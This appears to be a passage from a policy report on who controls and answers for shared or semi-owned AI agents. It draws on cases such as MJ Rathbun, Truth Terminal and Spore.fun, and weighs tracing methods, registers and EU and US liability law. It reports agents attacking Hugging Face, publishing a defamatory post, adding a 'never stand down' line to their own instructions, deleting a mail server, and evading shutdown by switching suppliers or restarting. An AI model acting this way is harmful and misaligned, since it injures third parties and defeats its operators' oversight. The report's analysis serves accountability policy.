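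Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach only from that email. The case therefore provides little evidence about shared ownership, but it shows that an agent with an obvious owner can go unsupervised for months.

In July, agents in another OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents also had one owner. Hyperdimensional's *On the loose*, a September 2026 commentary, calls them rogue but not sovereign, because they did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on.

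### A personal agent with a hidden operator

In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because contributions had to come from people. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, could tell that the contributor was an agent running on OpenClaw, free software for setting up a personal agent, but outsiders could not tell whose agent it was.

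Six days after the post appeared, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh relates the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The operator had set up the agent, MJ Rathbun, to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

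The operator supervised the agent very loosely. Most messages to it were five to ten words long, and when it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to deal with the comment without asking. The agent could also edit the file that described its own character, and the operator did not know when a line telling it never to stand down had got into that file. When people complained about the blog post, the operator told the agent to be more professional and left it running. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account has since become inactive.

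Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. These are guesses by the target of the post, but they hardly affect the question of control, because one person, the operator, could have stopped the agent that afternoon whether they had ordered the attack or ignored it.

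The model companies had only partial control. Any of them could have cancelled the operator's key, but the agent would then have carried on with another company's model. They are also a poor match for a butcher who feeds one dog, because they sell computing to thousands of customers and none of them had agreed to look after the agent.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the person who deployed the agent MJ Rathbun as unknown. The public does not know who the operator is, but the companies that sold the operator access to their models probably have a name or a payment card on file. Calling the agent ownerless would repeat the mistake of surveyors who take roaming pets for strays.

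### How often outsiders can identify an operator

There appears to be no reliable figure for the share of active agents whose operator an outsider could name. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of prominent agents, lists them by product, so it is better for finding out who makes an agent than who runs each copy. The difference matters most for software like OpenClaw. Hu and Rong note that anyone can modify such a harness and run it again, so an outsider who recognises the software still can't tell from that who operates it.

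Moltbook, a social network for agents, contained a huge amount of human activity posing as AI, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*. It had at first looked like a place to study thousands of agents together. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that put the human share at 54 per cent, though he was unsure whether those people typed the posts themselves or prompted their agents to write them.

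The 54 per cent figure is a reason to doubt stories about a colony of independent agents. It doesn't help estimate how many operators are identifiable, because people can be behind every post on a site and still be anonymous. The other 46 per cent of activity doesn't imply ownerless agents either, since somebody presumably set each one up.

Any survey would also have to say who is trying to identify the operator. Suppose a model company can name the customers behind 95 of 100 agents, a social media site has real names for 60, and a stranger insulted by an agent can find out who runs 10. A researcher could defend any of these figures as the identifiable share, just as a dog surveyor can defend several figures for the percentage owned. If operators ran published model weights on their own computers, the model company's figure would fall, because those operators would not be its customers.

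### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a performance artist from New Zealand, created in 2024 and released on the social network X. It asked for money, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it 50,000 dollars in bitcoin. According to Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) in *Trustless Autonomy*, fans launched a cryptocurrency token called GOAT in its honour, and the token's total value reached a billion dollars at its speculative peak. They describe the bot as managing its own X account and wallet, and write that supporters trust such agents because they have no human operator to manipulate them.

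Ayrey describes a good deal of human involvement. In Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says he selects among branches of the bot's output and steers towards the more novel ones. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that when Andreessen asked where to send the bitcoin, the bot made up an address. Ayrey then created a real wallet and corrected the post before the money disappeared. The bot's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey 1,000 dollars. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) adds that he asks the bot what it wants and tries to carry out its wishes.

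Ayrey may share control of the money. *Truth Terminal*, a short article about Andreessen's gift, says that withdrawals need approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council, though the article is weak evidence for such an important detail. Whatever the council's role, a person was able to arrange a sale of the bot's assets. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey privately sold the bot's holdings of another token, on condition that the tokens were held responsibly.

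People who bought GOAT could make the bot richer or poorer by trading, but buying the token does not seem to have given them any say in what it posted. MJ Rathbun nearly acquired the same kind of following. Somebody created a RATHBUN coin within two hours of the story spreading, and Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the operator. Such buyers have a financial interest in an agent's fame but cannot restrain the agent, so they are more like people who bet on a dog than people who feed one.

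Ayrey has considered putting Truth Terminal's assets in a charitable trust with a board to guide the bot's development, and by October 2025 he was building a non-profit foundation around it. If a board took over, several people would control the bot, but it would not be semi-owned as long as the trust was responsible for its actions. According to published accounts, Ayrey has most of the control, though the wallet may require a second person's signature.

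### Agents that token holders pay for

Some developers have tried to build agents that run without a person in Ayrey's position. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked with such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. The agents run partly on blockchains and partly in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. An agent can keep its wallet keys in one of these areas, where its developer cannot get them. One interviewee said that the developer of his team's agent could not get into its email or Twitter account.

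In a table comparing these agents with ordinary ones, Hu and colleagues list them as having diffused accountability and, by default, no kill switch. Several of the people they interviewed described the agents as less independent than this suggests. A manager at a financial software company pointed out that the models are not on the blockchain and that the agents act on centralised platforms. A developer at a gaming studio said that most agents today collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or API access. These admissions deserve some weight because the interviewees mostly build or study decentralised systems, and many have an interest in making their agents sound independent.

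Spore.fun is the closest example to several people feeding one dog. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) attributes it to Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a company that provides sealed computing. Each agent issues a token, which people buy if they think it will do well. When the token's total value reaches 500,000, presumably in dollars, the agent produces two new agents, and its token holders vote on what they will be like. If an agent's value falls too low, it "dies", and whatever is left in its wallet goes to its parent.

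Here the funding is spread out, so one buyer who sells makes little difference, although a general loss of interest would be fatal. Holders also have some influence over the next generation through votes, but they do not run the server. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said his team had added a kill switch that stops the server from running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Hu and Rong, citing their work on Spore.fun, write that blockchain-based agents already operate on infrastructure that no single party can terminate. Given this kill switch, that claim looks too strong, since whoever wrote the rule could presumably write a stricter one.

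It is less clear who is responsible for a Spore.fun agent. Hu and colleagues ask who would be responsible for the descendants of an agent that reproduces, but do not answer the question. Another of their interviewees said that although somebody else had launched the coin connected with his team's agent, "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". This is a developer's opinion, not a court's, but it suggests that at least some people who can switch an agent off expect to take the blame for it.

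Groups can also deliberately share the off switch through a multisig, an arrangement in which a change takes effect only if enough keyholders sign it, for example three out of five. Suppose each keyholder is reachable on 70 per cent of days, independently of the others. At least three will then be reachable on about 84 per cent of days, which is better than the 70 per cent for a single keyholder. If they lose interest in the agent and each is reachable on only 40 per cent of days, the figure for the group drops to about 32 per cent, which is worse than relying on one person.

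Votes by token holders have the same weakness. A group might require the owners of 20 per cent of the tokens to take part before a decision counts. If the price collapses and the owners of 85 per cent stop paying attention, the owners of the other 15 per cent cannot switch the agent off even if they all agree, and it will run until its money is gone. Hu and Rong list low participation among the known faults of such schemes, along with the power that voting by token gives to the rich.

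### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can become attached to a model as well as to an agent. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, and many people who relied on the older model's manner objected. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign to keep it.

The campaigners helped to pay for GPT-4o through their subscriptions, but OpenAI owned and hosted it, set its limits and eventually withdrew it. The 2025 protest worked because the company changed its mind. A chatbot that mainly answers messages is also a doubtful example of an agent.

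Some users try to preserve a persona by saving old conversations and giving them to another model. Each user has a separate copy on a personal account, so a thousand people doing this maintain a thousand copies rather than sharing one.

A group of users could run an AI companion together if its weights were published. Suppose 200 of them each gave 10 dollars a month towards a server that cost 1,500 dollars a month. If 50 left, the rest could still pay the bill. No single donor could shut the companion down by leaving, and none would have to feel responsible for what it told a lonely teenager. But the server rental would be in somebody's name, and that person could shut the companion down by emailing the hosting company.

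### How many semi-owned agents there are

| System | Who pays and hosts | Who limits it | Who claims it | Who can stop it | Shared control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agent | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| MJ Rathbun | One operator | The operator, loosely | The operator, anonymously | The operator | No |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, with donated money | Ayrey | Ayrey | Ayrey | Perhaps over the money |
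| A Spore.fun agent | Token buyers pay, Phala's network hosts | Its developers, with votes on offspring | Unclear | An automatic rule, probably also its developers | Partly |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Subscribers pay, OpenAI hosts | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |

None of these is a clear case of a semi-owned agent. Spore.fun is a possible one, because many people fund its agents and nobody has settled who is responsible for them, but its developers can probably still shut it down. Truth Terminal has many admirers and donors but, for most purposes, one keeper. A single company or person controlled each of the other three throughout, though the public did not always know who.

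Agents that nobody can switch off remain hypothetical. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title for AI systems that pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, and describes them as a near-term possibility. Hyperdimensional also predicts that they will eventually exist. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) casts more doubt on the products now on sale, noting that a wallet does not free an agent from human control, since an operator can still shut down the model or the machines the agent relies on.

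In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) borrow the word "feral" from biology to describe an agent whose owner has died or lost the keys, or whose owners have drifted apart as a group. They imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. Such an agent would freeze when its wallet ran out, and anybody could revive it years later by sending it money. An agent kept running by such gifts would be closer to an unowned dog that people feed than to a feral dog as this report uses the term. The work is openly speculative design, and its scenes are fiction. Botao Amber Hu also co-wrote *Trustless Autonomy* and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, so the three papers' agreement that ownerless agents are a serious prospect is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

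A few friends with a credit card could run a small shared agent like the football fans', without sealed processors or tokens, so some probably exist. The public would probably hear of one only after it had harmed someone, and the friends would then have good reason not to say who paid for it.

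## Whether shared AI agents leave the same gaps in control

Suppose six tenants in Lyon share an agent that collects complaints about local landlords and posts warnings online. Five of them each pay 10 euros a month, including Farid, who has the API key in his name. The sixth, Eva, runs the harness on a server she rents. They wrote the instructions together, and the agent's profile doesn't list any of their names. The agent then falsely accuses a landlord of stealing deposits. The landlord wants the post taken down, a correction published and compensation.

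He is in much the same position as the parents of a child bitten by the yellow dog, because several people kept the agent going and none of them will admit to running it. But he has some options that the parents lack.

### Counting agents without an answerable operator

Surveyors can roughly estimate the number of ownerless dogs because they can see dogs in the street. An agent on a website may look just like a person, and it has no body to show where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an agent speed up his internet connection. The agent starts 17 more agents, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap helpers. Three months later the FBI calls about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which agent was responsible or even how many took part.

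Counting the accounts that pay for agents would avoid some of this confusion, but victims and model companies each hold only part of the evidence. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out that a victim sees what an agent did but not the account behind it, while the model company sees the account but not what the agent did elsewhere.

Researchers propose tracing an agent to its account with a canary, a distinctive signal that an authorised body plants in something the agent will read, such as an invented reference number in a message. The harness passes the message to the model, so the number appears in the company's logs, and the company searches a short period of those logs to find the account. An operator who wants to hide could have software reword every message first. For such cases the researchers use the content itself as the signal, such as an unusual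 combination of topic and tone in a phone call, because an agent that loses that information can't do its job. They report near-perfect detection with simple canaries and good results with content-based ones when operators tried to evade them.

The method is meant for tracing one agent at a time, but it could also support a survey, much as paint marks do for dogs. Suppose a social network plants a canary for each of 1,000 accounts that it believes are agents, and model companies match 800 of them. The other 200 would include agents that run on their operators' own computers, agents that use companies outside the survey, and some people. They would be a remainder, like the unowned dogs in the Bangladeshi survey. The 800 matches would overstate the number of answerable operators, since one would lead to Farid, who says the agent isn't his.

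Nobody seems to have published such a survey, so the gap in counting is wider for agents than for dogs. Tracing hundreds of people who have done nothing wrong would also be hard to justify, though companies could protect them by reporting only the total number of matches.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching identifiers to some of agents' outputs and actions, which would let governments compile statistics on agents in high-risk settings. Those statistics would omit every agent without an identifier, just as dog registers omit unregistered dogs.

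### Who is responsible under European law

The European Union's AI Act places many of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". The European Commission's online guide to the Act defines both terms on its page *Article 3*.

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. Placing a system on the market requires commercial activity, which the tenants don't have. Putting it into service can include supplying it for one's own use, and commerce isn't part of that definition, so people who build an agent for themselves could be providers.

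The tenants' agent, however, does not carry anyone's name. On a literal reading, the tenants could avoid being its provider by staying anonymous. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by treating the name on the agent's profile as theirs.

It would then have to decide which of the six is the provider. The definition covers any "other body" as well as individuals and companies, but six people who share a monthly bill may not count as one. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the wording about having a system developed needs careful analysis, because it isn't obvious how much control or involvement it requires. A tenant who commissioned the agent would be a better candidate than one who started paying a year later.

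A deployer uses an AI system under its authority. Eva fits best, since she runs the harness and can stop it. But the definition excludes use "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The Commission's *Recital 13* repeats the exclusion, and Freshfields, a law firm, reads the definition as strictly limited to professional use. If the tenants run the agent in their spare time, none of them is a deployer, however much control they have. If a tenants' union employed Eva to run it, the union would probably be a deployer. If the agent began to sell advertising, the group would find the exclusion harder to rely on and might lose it without noticing.

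| Who | Provider of the agent? | Deployer of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A funder who only pays | Probably not | No |
| Farid, who pays and holds the key | Possibly, if he had it developed | Perhaps, but for the personal-use exclusion |
| Eva, the host | Possibly, if she put it into service | Yes, but for the personal-use exclusion |
| The company that rents out the server | No | Probably not |
| The model company | No, only of the model | No |

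The Act also defines an "operator" as a provider, deployer, manufacturer, importer, distributor or authorised representative, which leaves out people who only give money. Its definition of a recall assumes that somebody made the system available to deployers, so it doesn't easily fit an agent that has no deployers.

The gap is therefore much like the one left by dog laws that depend on ownership. It matters less to the landlord than it might seem, because the monitoring duty that Freshfields describes applies to high-risk systems, and an agent that complains about landlords probably isn't one. Finding a deployer also wouldn't by itself get him any money.

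Compensation depends on other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI as products. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault, even when a defect comes from something the system learned after release. A court will also presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence the court ordered it to produce. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025.

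The product directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a damaged reputation, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commerce. The landlord would have to sue for defamation, most likely against Eva and whoever else wrote the instructions. His chances may still be better than those of the bitten child's parents, because somebody set up the agent and told it to write about landlords, and a court can hold people responsible for that even if they never claimed the agent. The yellow dog may have been born behind the market without anyone choosing to breed him.

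Outsiders may deserve some of the blame too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request and without the owner's knowledge. If a rival had sent the tenants' agent a false complaint, the rival might be more at fault than any of the tenants.

### Reaching an agent when nobody answers

A team can vaccinate an unclaimed dog if a feeder holds it or a catcher nets it. Outsiders can also reach many agents without the operator's help. The website can delete the landlord's post, and the server company can suspend Eva. If a canary leads to Farid's account, the model company can warn him, slow the agent down or cut it off.

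These companies can stop an agent more easily than they can correct it. A model company handles the model's input and output, but it can't see the agent's tools or edit its instructions. If the false accusation is stored in the agent's memory, someone with access to the harness, probably Eva, has to remove it. A catching team can vaccinate the black dog and put him back by the dump, but outsiders can rarely fix an agent and leave it running. If the fault is minor, they may have to either tolerate the agent or shut it down.

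Tracing an agent can also take time. Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by OpenAI's agents, but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. The two companies made the connection only after separate investigations. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can trace individual incidents with existing records and legal powers, but they worry that there will be too many incidents to trace this way. Their own method works only if the model company keeps logs and cooperates, and it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model themselves.

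A stop order can also affect far more people than intended. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which could switch between companies' models, could have kept working while people the order didn't target lost access.

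### Shutting an agent down and starting it again

After a cull, surviving puppies and abandoned pets can replace the dogs that died. An agent whose account or server is closed is replaced only if its supporters care enough to start again. Another tenant can open an account if the model company closes Farid's, and Eva can rent from a competitor if the server company removes her. There don't seem to be any figures on how often groups do this.

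The effect of a shutdown depends on how quickly each side acts. If it takes the authorities T days to trace and stop an agent each time, and its supporters R days to restart it, the agent runs for this share of the time:

T / (T + R)

If tracing an agent takes 30 days and restarting it takes one, the agent runs 97 per cent of the time and the shutdowns achieve almost nothing. Cutting the tracing time to two days lowers that share to 67 per cent, and if restarting also took a week, it would fall to 22 per cent. Closing the agent's social media account might therefore do more than closing its server, because rebuilding an audience may take months, while renting a new server takes minutes.

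Five tenants who support an agent with 10 euros a month may also give up on it after a second shutdown, especially if the first one frightened them.

Shared AI agents differ most from dogs in how they can be removed. Account settings and logs usually record what an agent is allowed to do, and its host can often switch it off within seconds, while the black dog has no such record or switch. But switching an agent off can be less final than killing a dog, because supporters can copy the agent's instructions and memory and start it again elsewhere.

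### Cutting off hosting, payment and model access

Food limits how many dogs a town can support, though researchers have found no good evidence that clearing rubbish reduces their number. AI agents similarly need computing power to run. Arbel and colleagues base much of their argument on this need, reasoning that whoever controls an AI's resources has some control over its behaviour.

Suppliers of computing can cut off access more selectively than a council that fences off a dump. The fence deprives every dog that feeds there, while a model company can cancel one customer's key without affecting the others. The company also has a record of what each customer used.

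But an agent needs only one willing supplier. Suppose there are ten model companies, each of which would recognise and refuse a banned agent 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65 per cent. If each company refused 99 per cent of the time, the chance would still be about 10 per cent. The companies could share a list of banned customers, but Farid's name on the list would not stop another tenant from opening an account.

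Published weights weaken this control further, because a group can run the model with only its own computer and electricity. Payment companies could refuse to handle donations, but the tenants' payments are small enough to give Eva in cash. Supply controls are therefore likely to work best against agents that need an expensive model or a lot of money, and worst against small ones run by a few friends.

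### Identifiers and registers

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, even if the instance lasts for only a single conversation, so that anyone dealing with it could look up information about it. Chan considers IDs most justified where an AI system could have a large impact, such as by making payments or contacting people. By that standard, the tenants' agent would need an ID to email a landlord, but a program that sorts Eva's own photographs would not.

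An ID can also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. The tenants may fear eviction if their landlords learn who runs the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should lead to the user's identity, and how to prevent attackers from using IDs to target particular agents and their users. One compromise would be to show the public only a number and make the name available to a court or regulator. Chocron and colleagues' method avoids a public ID, because it identifies an account only after somebody has authorised a search.

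A basic register is not hard to build. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent number and a public profile, and its record must include a linked human operator. The tenants would have to agree on whom to list as the operator.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter register that would reject any agent with ambiguous ownership. A registered agent would hold a digital credential that expires and would have to check in regularly. If it lost its owner and stopped checking in, all participating services would refuse to deal with it. A street dog stays where it is when its carers lose interest, but an agent would lose access to these services unless someone kept renewing its credential. It could still use services that do not check credentials, and a group that wanted to stay hidden would use those.

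Three governments have taken up parts of these ideas. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, and it is before a Senate committee. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) summarises an earlier draft, under which companies that provide agents for tasks such as shopping, banking and travel booking would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. Only registered agents could act for users on large platforms, and the FTC could remove providers that broke the rules. A platform that refused an agent for security reasons would have to publish an explanation and give the provider time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The provider could also appeal to the FTC.

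Those safeguards would make it harder for a platform to shut out competitors by calling them unsafe. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't cover an agent that controls somebody's browser and looks to the platform like that person. The tenants could avoid registration by having their agent log in as Eva. The bill also has no rule for who bears the loss when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

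China plans a national platform that would give agents digital IDs, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare would also face mandatory filing and product recalls. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the market regulator published a seven-part standard in June, with one part on identity codes. But the country's latest plan doesn't yet specify how to verify an agent's identity or its authority to act for a user, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. Without that check, a digital ID is no better evidence of who owns an agent than a collar is of who owns a dog, since anyone could have put the collar on.

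Estonia's smaller proposal would let a private individual obtain a code for one agent, and a central database would show on whose behalf it acts. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that no ministry had approved the bill by the deadline. Cybernetica, a company that helped build the country's online public services, said adopting the bill as written would be dangerous. One of its managers warned that a code is little use unless the agent can prove its identity as securely as a person with a national ID card. The economic affairs minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that technical work was continuing in parallel and that registration would be voluntary.

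Ats Albre, president of the Estonian IT industry association, wants people to remain responsible for their agents. He compared an agent to a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owner is still to blame if it spreads a dog's mess across the floor. His comparison assumes that the dog and the robot have an owner. The tenants could register their agent in Estonia only if one of them presented it as their own.

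Any compulsory register would also burden open-source developers. A student who changes one line of OpenClaw and runs it for an afternoon might have to file a form, while a fraudster would ignore the rule. Limiting registration to agents that spend money or contact strangers would spare most hobbyists but do little to stop fraudsters.

### A responsible person and duties for hosts

Under São Paulo's law, a principal carer signs an undertaking for a community dog. A law could similarly require a group with an agent to name one person who will answer messages and stop the agent when necessary. Eva is the obvious choice, but she might refuse for the same reason the butcher might refuse to sign for the yellow dog. The group might then name whichever member has the least money to lose.

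The named person must also be able to stop the agent, or the register would only create what Hu and Rong call an incapacitation gap. A regulator could test this by asking Eva to pause the agent for ten minutes before accepting her registration, and again every year. The test would take little effort and would reveal a lost password before an emergency.

Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the framework, which is voluntary. That works for a bank or a shop, but it is less clear how it would apply to six tenants who share an agent and have never formed an organisation.

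Even if a group never names anyone responsible for its agent, server and model companies could be required to verify who their customers are, keep logs for a fixed period and act on authenticated stop requests within a set time. Arbel and colleagues compare such identity checks with the rules that require banks to know their customers. The checks would have identified Farid and Eva quickly in the Lyon case.

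Logs can contain private conversations, so a duty to search them needs limits. Chocron and colleagues propose that companies accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, search a narrow period and keep a record for auditors. A duty to stop agents on request also needs a right of appeal, since a dishonest landlord could use false complaints to silence tenants. The procedure in Warner's draft, with published reasons and time to correct a fault, would be a reasonable model. None of these measures would work for agents running on a server in an uncooperative country or on a home computer.

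### Making funders pay

Making feeders liable for dog bites might lead them to feed dogs in secret, and people who fund agents could react the same way. Suppose the landlord wins 20,000 euros and the court divides it equally among the five funders. Each would owe 4,000 euros, more than 33 years of contributions. A careful person would either stop paying or pay in a way that left no record.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) considers three ways to cover the damage an agent causes. Its human creator or operator could bear full liability, the agent could carry compulsory insurance, or it could put up cryptocurrency as collateral. The paper recommends relying mainly on the creator or operator at first, and more on insurance and collateral later. It warns that people with full liability will control their agents tightly and so limit what the agents can do. Tighter control would be an improvement for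 someone harmed by an unsupervised agent.

None of these models is aimed at a donor who has no say in what the agent does. If one agent in 1,000 caused 20,000 euros of damage each year, insurance would have to cost at least 20 euros a year per agent, or 4 euros for each of the five funders. That is affordable, but an insurer would need to know how many agents there are and how often they cause harm, and nobody has counted the agents.

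The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would focus on people with more control. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage could be liable, as could a developer who knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill is about hacking, so it wouldn't help a landlord in a defamation case. Somebody who only gives 10 euros a month probably doesn't "run" an agent.

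Whether funders knew about a problem would still be a sensible test of their liability. A tenant who didn't know about the false post would owe nothing, but one who kept paying after the landlord complained might owe a share of any later damage. This would give funders a reason to withdraw once they learned of a problem, without making every small donation risky.

Developers usually have more money than donors. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could help when a model is defective. In the Lyon case, the developer might reasonably reply that the tenants told the agent to accuse people. A volunteer who wrote a free harness may also have no more money than the tenants.

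Companies are also trying to pass responsibility to their customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. That term may settle a dispute between the provider and its customer, but it does not bind an injured third party who never agreed to it.

### Ordinary law or a new category

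Many lawyers and politicians think that existing law can deal with agents if courts apply it firmly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports a hearing at which Hawley called agents products and said that people who make them recklessly should pay for the harm. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes an official at Britain's data-protection regulator, who said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator also asked for evidence on agents to help it write guidance and a statutory code, so it evidently doesn't think the existing rules answer every question.

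Courts could also adapt the rule that makes employers liable for their employees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defines the test as control over how somebody works as well as over the result. Under that test, Eva and anyone else who wrote the instructions would be more exposed to liability than a tenant who only paid.

Ordinary property law might work even when nobody can trace the owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) would apply two old doctrines. Accession gives a person ownership of a thing connected to something they already have, so an agent on a server that only one person uses would belong to that person. First possession gives an ownerless thing to whoever takes control of it. Under this rule, an untraceable agent in a large company's cloud would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. If an agent wasn't worth owning,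 the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

Fagan is concerned mainly with untaxed income and wasted resources, and the proposal fits those problems better than it fits injuries. Few people would want an agent if they became liable for harm it had already done, so the new owner should answer only for what it does afterwards. Similarly, someone who adopts the yellow dog shouldn't have to pay for last year's bite. Rewarding the first person to get into an agent could also encourage people to break into agents whose owners are merely slow to answer messages, so a court or regulator would have to declare an agent ownerless before anyone could claim it.

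Arbel and colleagues think human liability will not be enough, because even a careful operator cannot foresee or check every decision an AI agent makes. They point out that if a shop employee commits a murder, the law can punish the employee as well as any manager who was at fault. To deter an AI agent in a similar way, the law would need a way to take something from it.

Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own but AI systems run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which would link it to the human owners. If the A-corp caused harm, it would pay damages from its own assets. The AI systems would need those assets for their own goals, so they would have a reason to prevent harm.

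This depends on the systems having goals stable enough for a fine to matter. The tenants' agent might have no record of the case unless somebody added it to its memory. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to eliminate badly organised A-corps until the survivors behave like coherent agents, but no A-corps exist yet to test the prediction. Other scholars are more pessimistic. Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime.

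A-corps would also be no better than ordinary companies at compensating victims if their owners left them short of money. The landlord would gain little by suing one with 50 euros in its account. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt the form voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. Groups that hide from registers would probably evade this requirement too.

The tenants could get much of the benefit now by forming an association, taking out insurance and putting the association's name on the agent's profile. The landlord would then know who to write to, and there would be money to pay him. If the tenants prefer to stay anonymous, he needs a quick and lawful way to learn Eva's name more than he needs a new kind of legal person. A new category is easier to justify for an agent that no human can stop, because finding its creator would not end the harm.
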